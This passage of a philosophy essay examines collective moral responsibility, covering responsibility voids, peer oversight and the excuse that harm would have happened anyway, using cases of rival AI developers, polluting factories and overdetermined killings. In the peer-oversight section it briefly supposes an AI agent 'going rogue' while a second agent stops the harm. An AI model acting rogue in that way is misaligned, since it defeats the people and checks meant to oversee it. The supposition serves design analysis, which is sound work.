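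Halpern sees the dependence on a model as a strength, because people can then argue about which model describes the world better. That is a fair defence when they disagree about facts, such as who supplied the chips, but it is less convincing when they disagree about who should have acted. For example, the decision to include a fourth state that had no developers but could have threatened sanctions depends on whether one thinks it had a duty to step in, and no formula applied afterwards can decide that.

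## Can a group be responsible when none of its members is?

Graded measures give some responsibility to everyone who came close to being pivotal. Under an older, binary principle, people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, called this the principle of alternate possibilities and argued that it was false. Computer scientists who study collective decisions have still built on the principle.

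*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) defines an agent as responsible for a harm if the harm happened and the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it *whatever the others did*. In its example, two factories share a river where 15 kg of pollutant kills the fish, and both dump all they have. If factory A has 20 kg and factory B has 10 kg, only A is responsible, because only A could have guaranteed that the fish survived. If each has 10 kg, both are responsible. If each has 20 kg and they decide at the same time, neither is responsible, because neither could have saved the fish if the other dumped.

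The four AI developers are in the same position as the two factories with 20 kg each. The disaster happens and, by this test, nobody is responsible for it, so there is a responsibility void.

The developers could still have prevented the disaster together. Jiang and Naumov explain that the standard formal approach is to hold responsible the smallest group that could have prevented the harm, which here means all four developers. On that approach, a group can be responsible when none of its members is. But this kind of responsibility is limited, because rival developers have no shared management that considered and rejected a joint plan, and blaming "the four of them" doesn't settle what any one of them owes. Jiang and Naumov add that group responsibility can create a "circle of blame", in which each member blames the next.

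### Three factories and three lakes

Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, use an example in which the order of decisions matters. Each of three factories must dump its pollutant into a lake. F1 can use Lake A or B, F2 can use B or C, and F3 can use A or C. If two factories choose the same lake, its fish die.

If the factories choose simultaneously, none of them can guarantee that all the fish survive. Whatever F1 does, F2 and F3 might both choose Lake C. F2 faces the same problem with Lake A, and F3 with Lake B. So no factory is responsible, whatever they all choose.

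This result depends on counting the death of fish in *any* lake as the harm. If only Lake B mattered, F1 could have protected it by using Lake A, and would be responsible for not doing so. Mohsen and Naumov reject that narrower description of the harm because F1 would protect one lake by endangering another.

Now suppose that F1 chooses first, then F2, then F3, and each sees the earlier choices.

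| F1 | F2 | F3 | Result | Responsible factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | All fish survive | – |
| A | B | A | Fish in A die | F3 |
| A | C | A | Fish in A die | None |
| A | C | C | Fish in C die | None |
| B | B | A | Fish in B die | None |
| B | B | C | Fish in B die | None |
| B | C | A | All fish survive | – |
| B | C | C | Fish in C die | F3 |

When the factories take turns, F3 becomes responsible in two of the six harmful cases. In those cases, the first two factories have chosen different lakes and left the third free, so F3 could save all the fish but doesn't. In the other four cases, F3 has no safe choice left.

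In those four cases, after F1 has chosen Lake A, F2 can choose B, which gives F3 the chance to save the fish, or C, which ensures that some die. Oddly, F2 isn't responsible even if it chooses C, because choosing B would not have guaranteed that the fish survived. Mohsen and Naumov note that F2 would be responsible under a different test, "seeing to it", by which an agent is responsible if its action removed the last possibility of avoiding the harm.

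### When taking turns helps

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, give an example in which taking turns removes the responsibility void. Ann, Bob and Charles are entering a salsa competition that requires a woman and a man in the same colour. Each owns a red, a white and a blue costume. If they choose independently and end up in three different colours, none of them could have guaranteed a match, so none is responsible. If Ann chooses first, either man can match her, so both are responsible if neither does. If Ann chooses last, she can match either man, so she alone is responsible if she doesn't.

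Their other example is closer to the AI case. In many US states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both the clemency board and the governor support clemency. If both refuse, neither is responsible under the strategy test, whichever decides first. The first to decide could not have guaranteed clemency by supporting it, and once the first has refused, the second cannot change the outcome. The case of the four developers has the same structure, with "build" in place of "refuse".

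*Higher-Order Responsibility* offers a way to find someone responsible even then. Suppose that A, B, C and D decide in that order whether to build. If only D builds, D is responsible in the ordinary sense. If C is the first to build, nobody is, because D might have built anyway. But C could have ensured that someone would be responsible for any disaster, because only D could have caused one if C had declined. Jiang and Naumov call this *second-order* responsibility, meaning responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible in the ordinary sense. By the same reasoning, B has third-order responsibility if it is the first to build, and A has fourth-order responsibility if it builds.

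They prove that when *n* agents each act once, in turn, someone is always responsible for a harm at some order no higher than *n*. Among the four developers, whoever builds first is therefore responsible and everyone who builds later is excused. This is hard to accept because it leaves D free to join in as soon as A has begun, although there is some case for blaming the company that started a race. A's fourth-order failure is also far removed from the disaster, and real companies don't make one decision each in a fixed order.

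### Who controls which decision

Another way to remove a void is to change who controls the decisions. If one company runs both F2 and F3, it can always save the fish. When F1 uses Lake A, the company sends its waste to B and C, and when F1 uses B, the company sends it to C and A. The company is therefore responsible for every harmful outcome. Merging F1 and F2 instead doesn't help, because F3 can still ruin any plan they make, and the same four cases remain without a responsible party.

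Mohsen and Naumov also ask whether a design can make several agents responsible for every harmful outcome. They call this *peer oversight*, or *k*-oversight when every harmful outcome has at least *k* responsible agents. Their example has six factories and three lakes. Each factory can use either of two lakes, each lake is within reach of four factories, and it now takes all four portions to kill a lake's fish. An AI agent called Pink controls the first three factories, and another, Purple, controls the last three. If Pink sends one portion to each lake, Purple can add at most two to any of them, so the fish survive. Purple can protect the fish in the same way. So if fish die, both agents are responsible, and if one agent goes rogue, the other can still prevent the harm.

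The main theorem is that whenever some division of control achieves *k*-oversight, *k* agents are enough to achieve it. The proof uses a count of the mistakes that still separate the current position from unavoidable harm. Each of the *k* agents controls the decisions at one level of this count. Harm occurs only if the count falls through every level, and each agent can always stop it from falling at its own level. An algorithm can find such a division, or show that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the diagram of possible decisions.

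No division of control can give the three-factory example two-oversight, because a single mistake by F2 can doom some fish. The same is true of the four developers if their decisions to build are the only decisions in the process, since any one of those decisions is enough to cause disaster. Putting all four projects under one owner would make only that owner responsible. Making two agents responsible would require new decisions, such as approvals from two independent regulators who can each block every system.

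### Missile keys and elected dictators

To launch American Minuteman II missiles, the President must authorise the launch and two officers must then turn their keys at the same time. Naumov and Tao (2025) point out in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* that if the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, since each could have prevented it alone. But if the country is under nuclear attack and the President decides not to retaliate, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch. The President could not have guaranteed a launch, because either officer might have refused to turn a key.

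Naumov and Tao then prove that, for any decision with two possible outcomes where everyone knows what has happened so far, the only way to ensure that someone is responsible for whichever outcome occurs is an *elected dictatorship*. In such a system, however the decision unfolds, at some point one agent could have guaranteed either outcome. For example, a dean may decide a question personally or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee a result, but the dean could have, and so remains responsible for whatever the committee decides.

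The theorem requires someone to be responsible for both outcomes. If only one outcome is a catastrophe, a veto over it is enough for responsibility, so accountability does not require concentrated power. The President and the two officers can each veto a launch, but none of them can guarantee one. The result also fails when there are three possible outcomes, because an agent may then be able to block any one of them without being able to choose which of the others occurs.

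Requiring unanimous agreement makes each member responsible for harmful action, but no one is responsible when the harm comes from inaction. Stopping all four developers requires each of them to stop, just as a launch with four keys requires every key to be turned. A treaty between two states has the same problem, because neither can guarantee that the other will sign. By the strategy test, neither state is responsible for the lack of a treaty, even if both refused to negotiate.

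The agent must also know the strategy. Naumov and Tao describe a contest in which Alice holds a long and a short straw and Bob draws one. Bob always has a winning choice, but it would be odd to blame him for losing when he can't tell the straws apart. When information is hidden in this way, elected dictatorships are no longer exactly the systems without voids.

### Responsible for different things

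Braham and van Hees use a weaker test and still find a conflict. The test requires only that a contributor had another option less likely to contribute to the outcome, so all four developers are responsible.

Voids are still possible on this weaker test. Two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and there are two equally likely places. They choose different ones and miss each other. Neither had an option with a better chance of success, so neither is responsible for the failed meeting.

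*Voids or Fragmentation* examines whether rules for collective decisions can rule out such cases, called voids. Braham and van Hees consider three conditions, without claiming that all rules should meet them: no single person can force every possible outcome, every feature of the outcome has someone responsible for it, and everyone who is responsible for anything is responsible for exactly the same features. They prove that in a large class of situations, no rules can satisfy all three. If no one can force every outcome in those situations, the rules can exclude voids only by allowing *fragmentation*, in which different people are responsible for different features of the outcome.

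The US presidential election of 2000 is an example. In Florida and New Hampshire, George W. Bush won although Al Gore and Ralph Nader together had more votes. On this account, Bush's voters were responsible for every feature of that result. Gore's voters were responsible for Nader's defeat but not for Bush's victory, since voting for Gore was the best way to prevent it. Nader's voters were responsible for Bush's victory because they could have made it less likely by voting for Gore, even though his victory was the opposite of what most of them valued.

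The theorem shows that any rules without a dictator produce a void or fragmentation in at least one possible case, not that every collective decision has one of these defects. It also treats almost any feature of an outcome as something somebody might have to answer for, including some that nobody would care about. Braham and van Hees accept this criticism in part, but reply that their proof doesn't need every feature, so the voids are unlikely to be confined to trivial features.

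They would rather accept fragmentation than voids, and they think fragmentation is sometimes even desirable, because it can reflect real differences in what people contributed. A void after a disaster such as the gas leak at Bhopal or the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* would let culpable managers escape blame and weaken the incentive to prevent another disaster. With fragmentation, people must argue about which features matter most. After an AI catastrophe, one company might be responsible for its happening a year earlier than it otherwise would have, and another for its spreading to a second country. Comparing their blame would require weighing the earlier date against the wider spread, which is difficult but seems better than having nobody to blame.

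### Voids as design faults

If a void comes from the way a decision is organised, reorganising the decision can remove it. *Responsible Mechanism Design* (Naumov 2026) proposes a new field for doing this. Its three main tools are changing the order in which agents act, limiting what they know, and redistributing control.

This is a useful way to think about dangerous technology because it turns a dispute about blame into a question that someone can act on before a disaster. If a government finds that no company can prevent a disaster alone, it can create a licensing body with the power to do so. But the formal goals are not the same as safety, and some of the proposed improvements seem to make things worse.

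One of Naumov's goals is to avoid *diffusion*, in which more than one agent is responsible for the same harm. He imagines three self-driving cars approaching an intersection. They collide if all three slow down or all three keep their speed. If they choose in turn and see the earlier choices, the second and third cars can both prevent a collision, so both are responsible if one happens. Hiding the first car's choice from the second removes the diffusion, because the second car can no longer guarantee safety and only the third is responsible for a collision.

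He suggests a similar change to the Uber vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg. In his simplified model, both the automated system and the human driver could have prevented the collision. If the driver alone could decide when to take over, the automated system would no longer have a strategy that guaranteed safety, and the driver would be solely responsible. This would make responsibility clearer, but the driver was already the only one to face criminal liability, and the manufacturer would have less reason to improve the automation.

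Under peer oversight, the same fact, that two agents could each have prevented the harm, counts as a protection. This seems the better view for catastrophes. Diffusion of responsibility may encourage people to wait for someone else to act, but a second agent who can stop a disaster is worth having even if that complicates the later inquiry.

Finding a good design can also be hard. Jiang and Naumov study systems in which agents act once each, in a fixed order, and a logical formula specifies which combinations of actions are acceptable. Checking such a system for diffusion is Π₂-complete, checking it for voids is Π₃-complete, and checking that it has neither defect is, surprisingly, only Π₂-complete. Nobody knows an efficient general method for problems in either category. These results are compatible with Mohsen and Naumov's fast algorithm because that algorithm takes a full diagram of the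 possible decisions as its input. With *n* agents making one yes-or-no choice each, the diagram can have 2ⁿ endpoints, so it quickly becomes too large to write down. Jiang and Naumov conclude that systems free of both defects exist "in abundance" but that designing them takes ingenuity.

Designers also need the authority to redistribute control. The company in the lakes example could save the fish because somebody had put two factories under one management. Nobody can do the same for competing developers in different countries, and creating an authority that could would require much of the cooperation whose absence caused the void.

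### Is a guarantee too much to ask?

Mohsen and Naumov describe three people who vote by secret ballot on whether to spare a cat. All three vote to kill it. None of them could have guaranteed the cat's survival, because the other two votes were enough to kill it, so nobody is responsible by the strategy test. No single vote made the death certain, so nobody is responsible by the "seeing to it" test either. Yet Mohsen and Naumov say that most people would hold all three responsible.

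The strategy test can even excuse actors who *were* pivotal. In an example from *Responsible Mechanism Design*, factory *a* has 20 kg of pollutant, *b* and *c* have 10 kg each, and again 15 kg kills the fish. All three decide simultaneously. Factory *a* dumps nothing, *b* and *c* both dump, and the fish die. If either *b* or *c* had held back, the fish would have lived. Under the test, however, neither is responsible, because *a* could have dumped its 20 kg, and then the fish would have died anyway. Two AI developers whose systems jointly caused a disaster could use the same excuse by pointing to a careful rival that could have caused one but didn't.

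A case by William Rowe raises a similar doubt about whether responsibility requires any power to prevent the outcome. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes it, you throw a switch that sends a train down a track, where it kills a dog. Unknown to you, someone else was ready to throw the switch if you didn't. You could not have prevented the dog's death, but Rowe holds that you are responsible for it.

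Under a less demanding test, an agent is responsible if it did not make its best effort to prevent the harm. The three voters did not, because voting to spare the cat could only have helped. Duijf and Van De Putte study committees that vote on several criteria and combine the results into a decision. They show that this kind of test leaves no responsibility voids when the combining rule is monotonic, meaning that more support for a criterion never counts against the proposal. The disaster caused by the four developers is monotonic in a similar sense, because building another system never makes it less likely. Mohsen and Naumov object that best effort makes sense only when everyone acts once and at the same time, and that its meaning is unclear over a sequence of decisions. This is a problem for applying the test to AI development, where a company might reasonably think that its best effort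 is to stay in the race now and push for a joint halt later.

It makes more sense to demand a guarantee when designing a system than when assigning blame. A regulator has good reason to want at least one body that can stop a catastrophe even if everyone else behaves badly. After a catastrophe, an actor that knew it had this power and could reasonably have used it cannot excuse itself by pointing to what others might have done. But lacking this power is a weak excuse, because *b* and *c* lacked it too, and either could have saved the fish by dumping nothing.

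## Is "it would have happened anyway" a good excuse?

People tend to defend themselves by saying that their conduct made no difference, because someone else would have done the same thing. Few say that they could not have guaranteed a good outcome. AI laboratories and governments both use the first excuse. Tony Blair defended British arms sales in July 2002 by saying that otherwise "someone else supplies the arms that we supply", as Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* reports.

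In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research. But if he turns the job down, someone else will take it, so he sees no point in refusing.

Glover found this excuse hard to accept because it would apply to almost anything, since someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber. He also found it hard to refute, at least for consequentialists, who hold that an act is wrong only if some alternative would have had better results. If the results are the same either way, a consequentialist seems to have no grounds to object.

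Bernard Williams describes a case in which the excuse is stronger still. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. His wife works to support the family, and the strain is harming the children. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If George refuses, his family will suffer, and the post will go to a chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research along faster.

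Under utilitarianism, the kind of consequentialism that aims at the greatest total happiness, George should take the job. Williams thought this answer was wrong and left out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". George has built part of his life around opposing such weapons. Williams argued that it is absurd to expect him to set that aside whenever other people's plans happen to make working on the weapons the efficient choice.

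Glover called the idea behind such refusals the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist, who said that a brave person may be unable to keep lies out of the world but can refuse to let them in himself. Glover objected that other people may suffer so that one person can avoid doing wrong. Williams partly agreed. In his second example, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen villagers from a firing squad by shooting a twentieth, whom the soldiers will otherwise kill along with the rest. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. He left open why the two cases differ, but one obvious reason is that Jim's refusal would lead to nineteen more deaths, while George's would do much less harm.

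### Does the act really make no difference?

Glover's own reply to the scientist was to look more closely at the consequences. If the scientist makes weapons, he gives up useful research he could have done instead, whereas the person who would replace him might not have done useful research anyway. Refusing on principle may make weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues. If he took the job and campaigned against weapons work, he would look like a hypocrite, and years of working in bad faith might make him less honest in other parts of his life.

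Some of these side effects are self-reinforcing, and Glover called them *spirals*. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, so more people sell. One refusal could likewise make the next one easier, although nobody can say in advance how many refusals would start a spiral.

Williams distrusted this kind of argument. He wrote that some of the side effects utilitarians mention are so unlikely that nobody would accept them if they didn't lead to the respectable answer. Glover conceded that side effects will not always justify refusing the job. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects has little influence to lose and a lot to gain from taking it, and Glover thought he should take it if the balance of effects favours doing so.

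Other acts seem to make no difference only because their effects are too small to notice. In Glover's example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one plate of 100 beans. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before.

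Under Glover's principle of divisibility, when harm is a matter of degree, an act that does a hundredth of a noticeable harm counts as doing a hundredth of it rather than none. The principle applies to someone who leaves a heater on during a power shortage and prolongs everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second. It doesn't apply to elections, because a candidate wins just as completely by one vote as by a thousand. Climate change is at least partly like the blackout. The disaster that any one of four AI systems would cause is like the election, so the principle doesn't answer developer A's excuse.

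A natural response to this excuse is to ask what would happen if everyone acted that way. The philosopher David Lyons argued that a fair version of this question has to describe the act fully, including the fact that others will do it anyway. Everyone would then be building dangerous systems only where someone else would otherwise have built one, so the outcome would be the same. Leaving out what others do gives a different answer, but it can also give terrible advice. Glover mentions a country that disarms because universal disarmament would be good, and is then destroyed by a rival that kept its weapons.

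Fairness may be a better objection in some cases. Suppose the disaster needs two systems, and B, C and D have all stopped building theirs at great expense. A can now build its system without causing the disaster, but only because the other three stopped. Glover thought that such unfairness matters only when it makes things harder for the others, as when one person stops helping to push a car uphill. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, replies that people who care about fairness think it is bad even when it burdens nobody.

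### What several people do together

Two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made the victim worse off, given what the other did. Derek Parfit argued that each man still acted wrongly, because together they harmed the victim.

This view raises the difficult question of how a group's wrongdoing becomes an individual's. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, points out that a member of a group is not the group. If the group has a duty to act differently, it is unclear whether each member inherits that duty, or what members should do when the group's duty conflicts with their own.

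Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), an unpublished draft, he held that groups make no decisions beyond those of their members, so only individuals can deserve blame. How much blame each shooter deserves depends on what he had reason to believe and what he was trying to do.

If neither man knew about the other, each had every reason to think he was ending a life that would otherwise have continued. Both are guilty of attempted murder, and Parfit thought they deserved no less blame than a successful murderer. If they had agreed to shoot, each made it more likely that the other would shoot, and each acted wrongly when he made the agreement, when the death was not yet overdetermined.

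In the hardest version, the two men have no agreement, but each is certain that the other will fire. Parfit could only ask why they shot. They might have been following orders or trying to spare each other the burden of being the killer, and some such motives may deserve blame. This is a weak point in his account, since the victim's family would surely have more to complain about than the shooters' motives.

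Complete certainty is rare, however. Parfit thought that if holding back has no downside, each person ought to do it when there is even the slightest chance that enough others will too, because it can't make things worse and might make them better. But if holding back alone has a downside, it may make the outcome slightly worse, and the argument no longer automatically holds. George is in this position, because refusing the job alone would harm his family and speed up the research.

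### A small chance of a large effect

When holding back does have a downside, a consequentialist has to weigh it against the chance of preventing harm. Parfit illustrates this kind of reasoning with ten miners trapped together by rising water, who are equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and nobody if they are in shaft B, and closing the second does the reverse. Closing a third gate saves nine in either case. Closing the third gate is the right choice because it saves nine lives, compared with an average of five for each of the others, even though one of the others would certainly have saved all ten.

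Kagan applies this reasoning to people who buy factory-farmed chickens. A butcher might order a new crate of 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases then have no effect on the number of chickens raised, but one in every 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know which purchase that will be has a 1/25 chance of causing an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect is one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered each bird separately.

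The philosopher Mark Budolfson objects that the chance can be far too small for this argument to work, because real supply chains have slack. Suppose the butcher nearly always sells between 80 and 90 chickens a week, orders four crates and throws away what is left. He would cut his order to three crates only if sales fell to 75, so one customer's decision not to buy matters only in a week when sales would otherwise have been exactly 76. If that happens once in 10,000 weeks, the expected effect of buying a chicken is 25/10,000, or 0.0025 chickens, which is 400 times smaller than Kagan's figure. The average effect of all purchases is therefore a poor guide to the expected effect of one.

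The case of the four developers shows how much depends on these probabilities. Suppose the disaster would kill a million people and any one system is enough to cause it. A's stopping would then prevent those deaths only if B, C and D stopped too.

| Chance that each rival stops (independently) | Chance that all three stop | Expected lives saved if A stops |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 125,000 |
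| 10% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.0001% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.0000001% | 0.001 |

A still has a very strong reason to stop if each rival is 90 per cent certain to continue, but almost no reason of this kind if each is 99.9 per cent certain to. The rivals' decisions are also unlikely to be independent. If the same warning sign would persuade all three, the chance that they all stop could be close to the chance that one does, and much higher than in the table. A company that profits from continuing has a motive to overstate how certain its rivals are to continue.

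The philosopher Julia Nefsky thinks it is a mistake to look for a difference, however improbable, that a single act might make. In her view, an act can *help* bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, provided the outcome could still fail to come about partly because too few people act this way. One of Parfit's examples fits her view. Many wounded men lie thirsty in the desert, and each of many helpers can pour a pint of water into a cart that will carry it to them. Each pint gives every man only a drop, but it helps as long as the men might go thirsty because too few people gave water. Once the cart is full, any further pint overflows and doesn't help anyone.

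On this view, A can help prevent the disaster by stopping while the others are still undecided, but not once B has already released a system that nobody can recall. The main difficulty is deciding how much A should give up to help. If a contribution probably won't change the outcome, it is hard to see why it should outweigh a smaller but certain benefit elsewhere.

### Three boats on a lake

All these replies concern what people should do. Blaming people for a harm that has already happened requires a different kind of argument, and *Joint Responsibility without Individual Control* (Björnsson 2010) offers an unusually clear case for testing one.

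Alice, Bill and Cecil each keep a small boat on a lake. One spring day each paints their boat and, without the others knowing, pours the leftover solvent into the water. Each is vaguely aware that this could affect the wildlife but finds safe disposal a nuisance. The solvent spreads and stops micro-organisms from reproducing, so the fish starve. Solvent from any two of them would have been enough to kill the fish, but solvent from one would not.

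The fish would have survived if any two of the three people had acted differently, but not if only one had. The three had no plan and were not a group in any ordinary sense, because none of them knew what the others were doing. Yet Björnsson says that almost everyone he has asked about the case thinks they are responsible for the death of the fish, and not just for being careless.

The three seem responsible even if none of them made the fish more likely to die. Björnsson shows this by changing the chemistry so that the poisoning becomes slower and easier to disrupt once the lake holds more than two people's solvent. Each person then made the fish slightly safer, given what the other two did.

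His explanation is that the fish died because Alice, Bill and Cecil didn't care enough. On this view, people are responsible for a bad outcome when their lack of concern explains it in a normal way. Their lack of concern still explains the outcome if they didn't know the solvent was dangerous because they couldn't be bothered to read the warnings on the can. If a man called Dave poisons the lake to punish them for their indifference, their indifference helps explain why the fish died, but not in a normal way, and Dave is responsible instead.

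Björnsson's view has the surprising result that a polluter's responsibility can depend on whether the rest of the poison comes from people or from nature. In a variant of the case, a rare natural process in the mud produces just enough poison to kill the fish, and Adam carelessly adds his solvent. Most people are reluctant to hold Adam responsible for the fish's death, although he behaved just as Alice did. Björnsson takes this as evidence that the responsibility in the first case is essentially joint, since the indifference of three people explains the death there, whereas Adam's indifference explains very little.

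This account plausibly describes how people talk. Uncomfortably, though, it implies that Alice would be responsible for the dead fish if the rest of the poison came from her neighbours but not if it came from the mud, even though she could not have known which. It also depends on a judgement about how much people *ought* to care. Björnsson accepts this and concludes that responsibility for collective outcomes is deeply normative, so we can't determine it from the causal structure alone.

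### Avoiding a contribution

Braham and van Hees reach the same conclusion about the boat owners for a different reason. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* requires only that a person had an opportunity to avoid contributing, and Alice had one because she could have taken her solvent to a safe place.

Stopping isn't always enough to avoid contributing, though. If developer A closes its project and sells its chips and research to B, A's work may still become part of the system that causes the disaster. To use the opportunity that Braham and van Hees have in mind, A would have to keep its work out of anyone else's project.

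Conditional plans, which caused a problem for the NESS test in the case of the two assassins, also come up here. Björnsson, discussing a manuscript by Braham and van Hees, imagines that Alice builds a device to empty her bucket into the lake only if the others fail to poison it. The others do poison it, so the device never operates. The same remedy works here, because Alice's solvent never reaches the water.

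Adam's case is harder. His solvent and part of the poison from the mud were together enough to kill the fish, and that part alone would not have been enough. So he passes the NESS test, and he too could have avoided contributing. Either he is as responsible as Alice or the test needs a further condition.

Björn Petersson also defends a role for causation in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004). An act in an overdetermining set makes no marginal contribution, which is the difference an act makes given everything else that happened. But each of these acts still has some other causal relation to the harm, and Petersson argues that this relation can make the act wrong. He prefers this to saying that mere participation is bad in itself, a view that Ben Eggleston thinks Parfit's earlier argument implies.

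A causal condition has the practical advantage of helping to show who is to blame. It excludes a fourth boat owner who was just as careless on a different lake, because that owner did nothing to these fish. Björnsson can exclude this owner too, because indifference on another lake doesn't explain why these fish died. The two approaches differ more over failures to act. In one of Björnsson's cases, which resembles that of the man under the beam, three walkers ignore a woman's cries from a well. He thinks their indifference explains why nobody saved her, although they played no part in the process that killed her. A causal condition reaches the same result only if ignoring her cries can be a cause of her death, which is disputed.

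An act can be one of the causes of a harm but contribute very little to it. Katz argues that a consumer's single purchase helps cause a massively overdetermined wrong without making a difference to it. This leaves open how much such a small contribution should matter.

*You Just Didn't Care Enough* (Gunnemyr and Touborg, 2023) combines causation with the idea that blame depends on how much someone cared. On this account, a process must connect a cause to the outcome, and the cause must make the outcome more *secure*, meaning that more would have to change to prevent it. After all three boat owners poured their solvent into the lake, the fish would have survived only if two of them had chosen differently. If Alice had kept hers, a different choice by either Bill or Cecil would have been enough. She therefore made the death more secure, although it would have happened without her. Her unused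 device would also have made it more secure, but no process connects the device to the death.

This is close to the count of changes used to calculate the degree of responsibility, but it settles whether Alice was a cause and leaves the amount of blame as a separate question. Its weakness is that it is unclear which changes to count. Adam also made the death more secure, since the mud would have had to produce much less poison for the fish to survive. Excluding him requires treating the mud as fixed and other people's choices as open. That may be reasonable in ethics, but it is hard to justify if Bill and Cecil were as certain to pour their solvent as the mud was to produce poison.

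### Taking part in a shared wrong

Christopher Kutz, by contrast, argues that people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong are accountable for all of it, whatever difference they made as individuals. Thousands of airmen took part in the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, and the city would still have burned if any one of them had stayed at home. On his view, each airman is accountable for the whole raid because he meant to do his part in it.

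This fits the employees of one AI company well, because they know they are building something together. It doesn't fit the boat owners, who had no common project, and it doesn't fit rival developers very well, since each is trying to get ahead of the others.

*Interconnected Blameworthiness* (Collins and de Haan, 2021) argues that Kutz's principle makes people answerable for too much, even inside a group. Suppose one person leads a mob into a street by shouting that the shops are ready to be looted, and another slips in later and steals from a shop that is already open. Kutz's principle makes both accountable for all the looting. Or suppose three siblings set out to protect a fourth from a bully. Two tell the bully off, but the eldest, to their complete surprise, beats him up. On Kutz's view, all three are accountable for the beating, although perhaps not to the same degree.

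Collins and de Haan therefore distinguish the *scope* of blame (what someone is to blame for) from its *degree* (how much they are to blame). In their view, the scope grows the more the members of a group share an intention, influence one another and know what the others are doing. If the members have no such connections, each is to blame only for a separate portion of the harm. If they have some, the portions overlap, so members share the blame for one another's contributions. Each member is to blame for all of the harm only when the connections are closest.

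Competing developers fall between actors who share a goal and actors who have no connection. They read each other's announcements, hire each other's staff and speed up in response to each other's releases, so developer A would be to blame for part of what developer B does if A's progress encouraged it. The boat owners had no connection to one another, so each should be to blame for only a portion of the harm, but no particular portion of the dead fish can be attributed to Alice.

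*From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (Ludwig, 2019) rejects what it calls the *absolution principle*, the claim that group members aren't responsible for a harm if their contributions weren't necessary for it. It also rejects a related *dilution principle*, which makes responsibility proportional to a person's causal contribution. Ludwig's argument starts with ten men who beat another man to death with equal numbers of equally hard blows, all of them necessary. If each were responsible for only a tenth of a death, nobody would be responsible for the killing that all ten intended. They could also reduce their guilt by recruiting more attackers, and with a million attackers nobody would bear any significant blame.

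Ludwig concludes that each of the ten men is as responsible as if he had acted alone, and argues that this holds even when some of the blows are unnecessary. That step is convincing, because nobody would think better of the men on learning that nine of them would have been enough to kill their victim. Ludwig also extends the conclusion to harms that people foresee but do not intend. This is more doubtful, since much of what seems bad about the gang is that its members wanted the man dead.

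### Responsibility is not a pie

Dilution seems natural to people who picture responsibility for an outcome as a pie of fixed size, a picture Zimmerman rejected with the boulder example. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls this picture the *pie fallacy* and tests it on three shootings. In the first, A alone shoots and kills someone. In the second, A and B fire together, and either bullet would have been enough to kill the victim. In the third, they fire together at someone so tough that it takes both bullets to kill them.

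Kaiserman argues that A is as responsible in the second case as in the first, because A's bullet was a complete cause of the death and B's arrival did not weaken that connection. In the third case A is less responsible, because A's bullet only contributed to what killed the victim. B's guilt is not the reason, since A would have been exactly as responsible if the second bullet had come from a gun that went off by accident on a shelf. How responsible someone is for an outcome depends on that person, the outcome and the relations between them, not on how responsible anyone else is.

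If this is right, grading by pivotality gets the comparison backwards:

| Case | Could A have saved the victim by not firing? | A's degree of responsibility, 1/(k+1) | A's responsibility, according to Kaiserman |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fires alone | Yes | 1 | Full |
| Either bullet is enough | No | 1/2 | Full |
| It takes both bullets | Yes | 1 | Partial |

The formula gives A a lower grade when B's bullet would have been enough on its own, while Kaiserman gives A a lower grade when A needed B's help. This is another reason to read the formula as a measure of power rather than blame.

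The third case is more disputed. Zimmerman thinks that A is fully responsible there too, because every killing depends on other conditions, even if only the absence of a wall between the gun and the victim. Kaiserman replies that the second bullet is a cause of the death, while the missing wall is a background condition. People make this distinction in everyday life, but they can draw it in different places, as the example of the forest fire and its oxygen showed.

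Kaiserman's view also conflicts with Björnsson's. The gun on the shelf plays the same role as the poisonous mud, and in Kaiserman's view A's responsibility doesn't depend on whether the other cause was a person. Adam would then be just as responsible for the fish as Alice. This seems a better principle for assigning blame, because the two made the same choice for the same reasons. Björnsson may still be right about why people hesitate to blame Adam, who can point to a natural event that was enough to kill the fish by itself.

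The four developers, each of whose systems is enough to cause the disaster, are all fully responsible, and adding a fifth developer doesn't change that. Compensation is different because victims should not collect more than they lost, so whatever one company pays reduces what the others owe. A method that divides a fixed total, such as the Shapley value, is therefore better suited to dividing compensation than to assigning responsibility.

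### When the excuse still counts

Hardly anyone in this debate treats "it would have happened anyway" as a complete excuse. It comes closest to being one for a strict consequentialist who is certain that the others will carry on, has checked for side effects and has no better alternative. Glover accepts that taking the job would not be wrong in such a case. But he distinguishes between judging people's actions and judging their character, so he could admire a scientist who refused the job while thinking the refusal a mistake.

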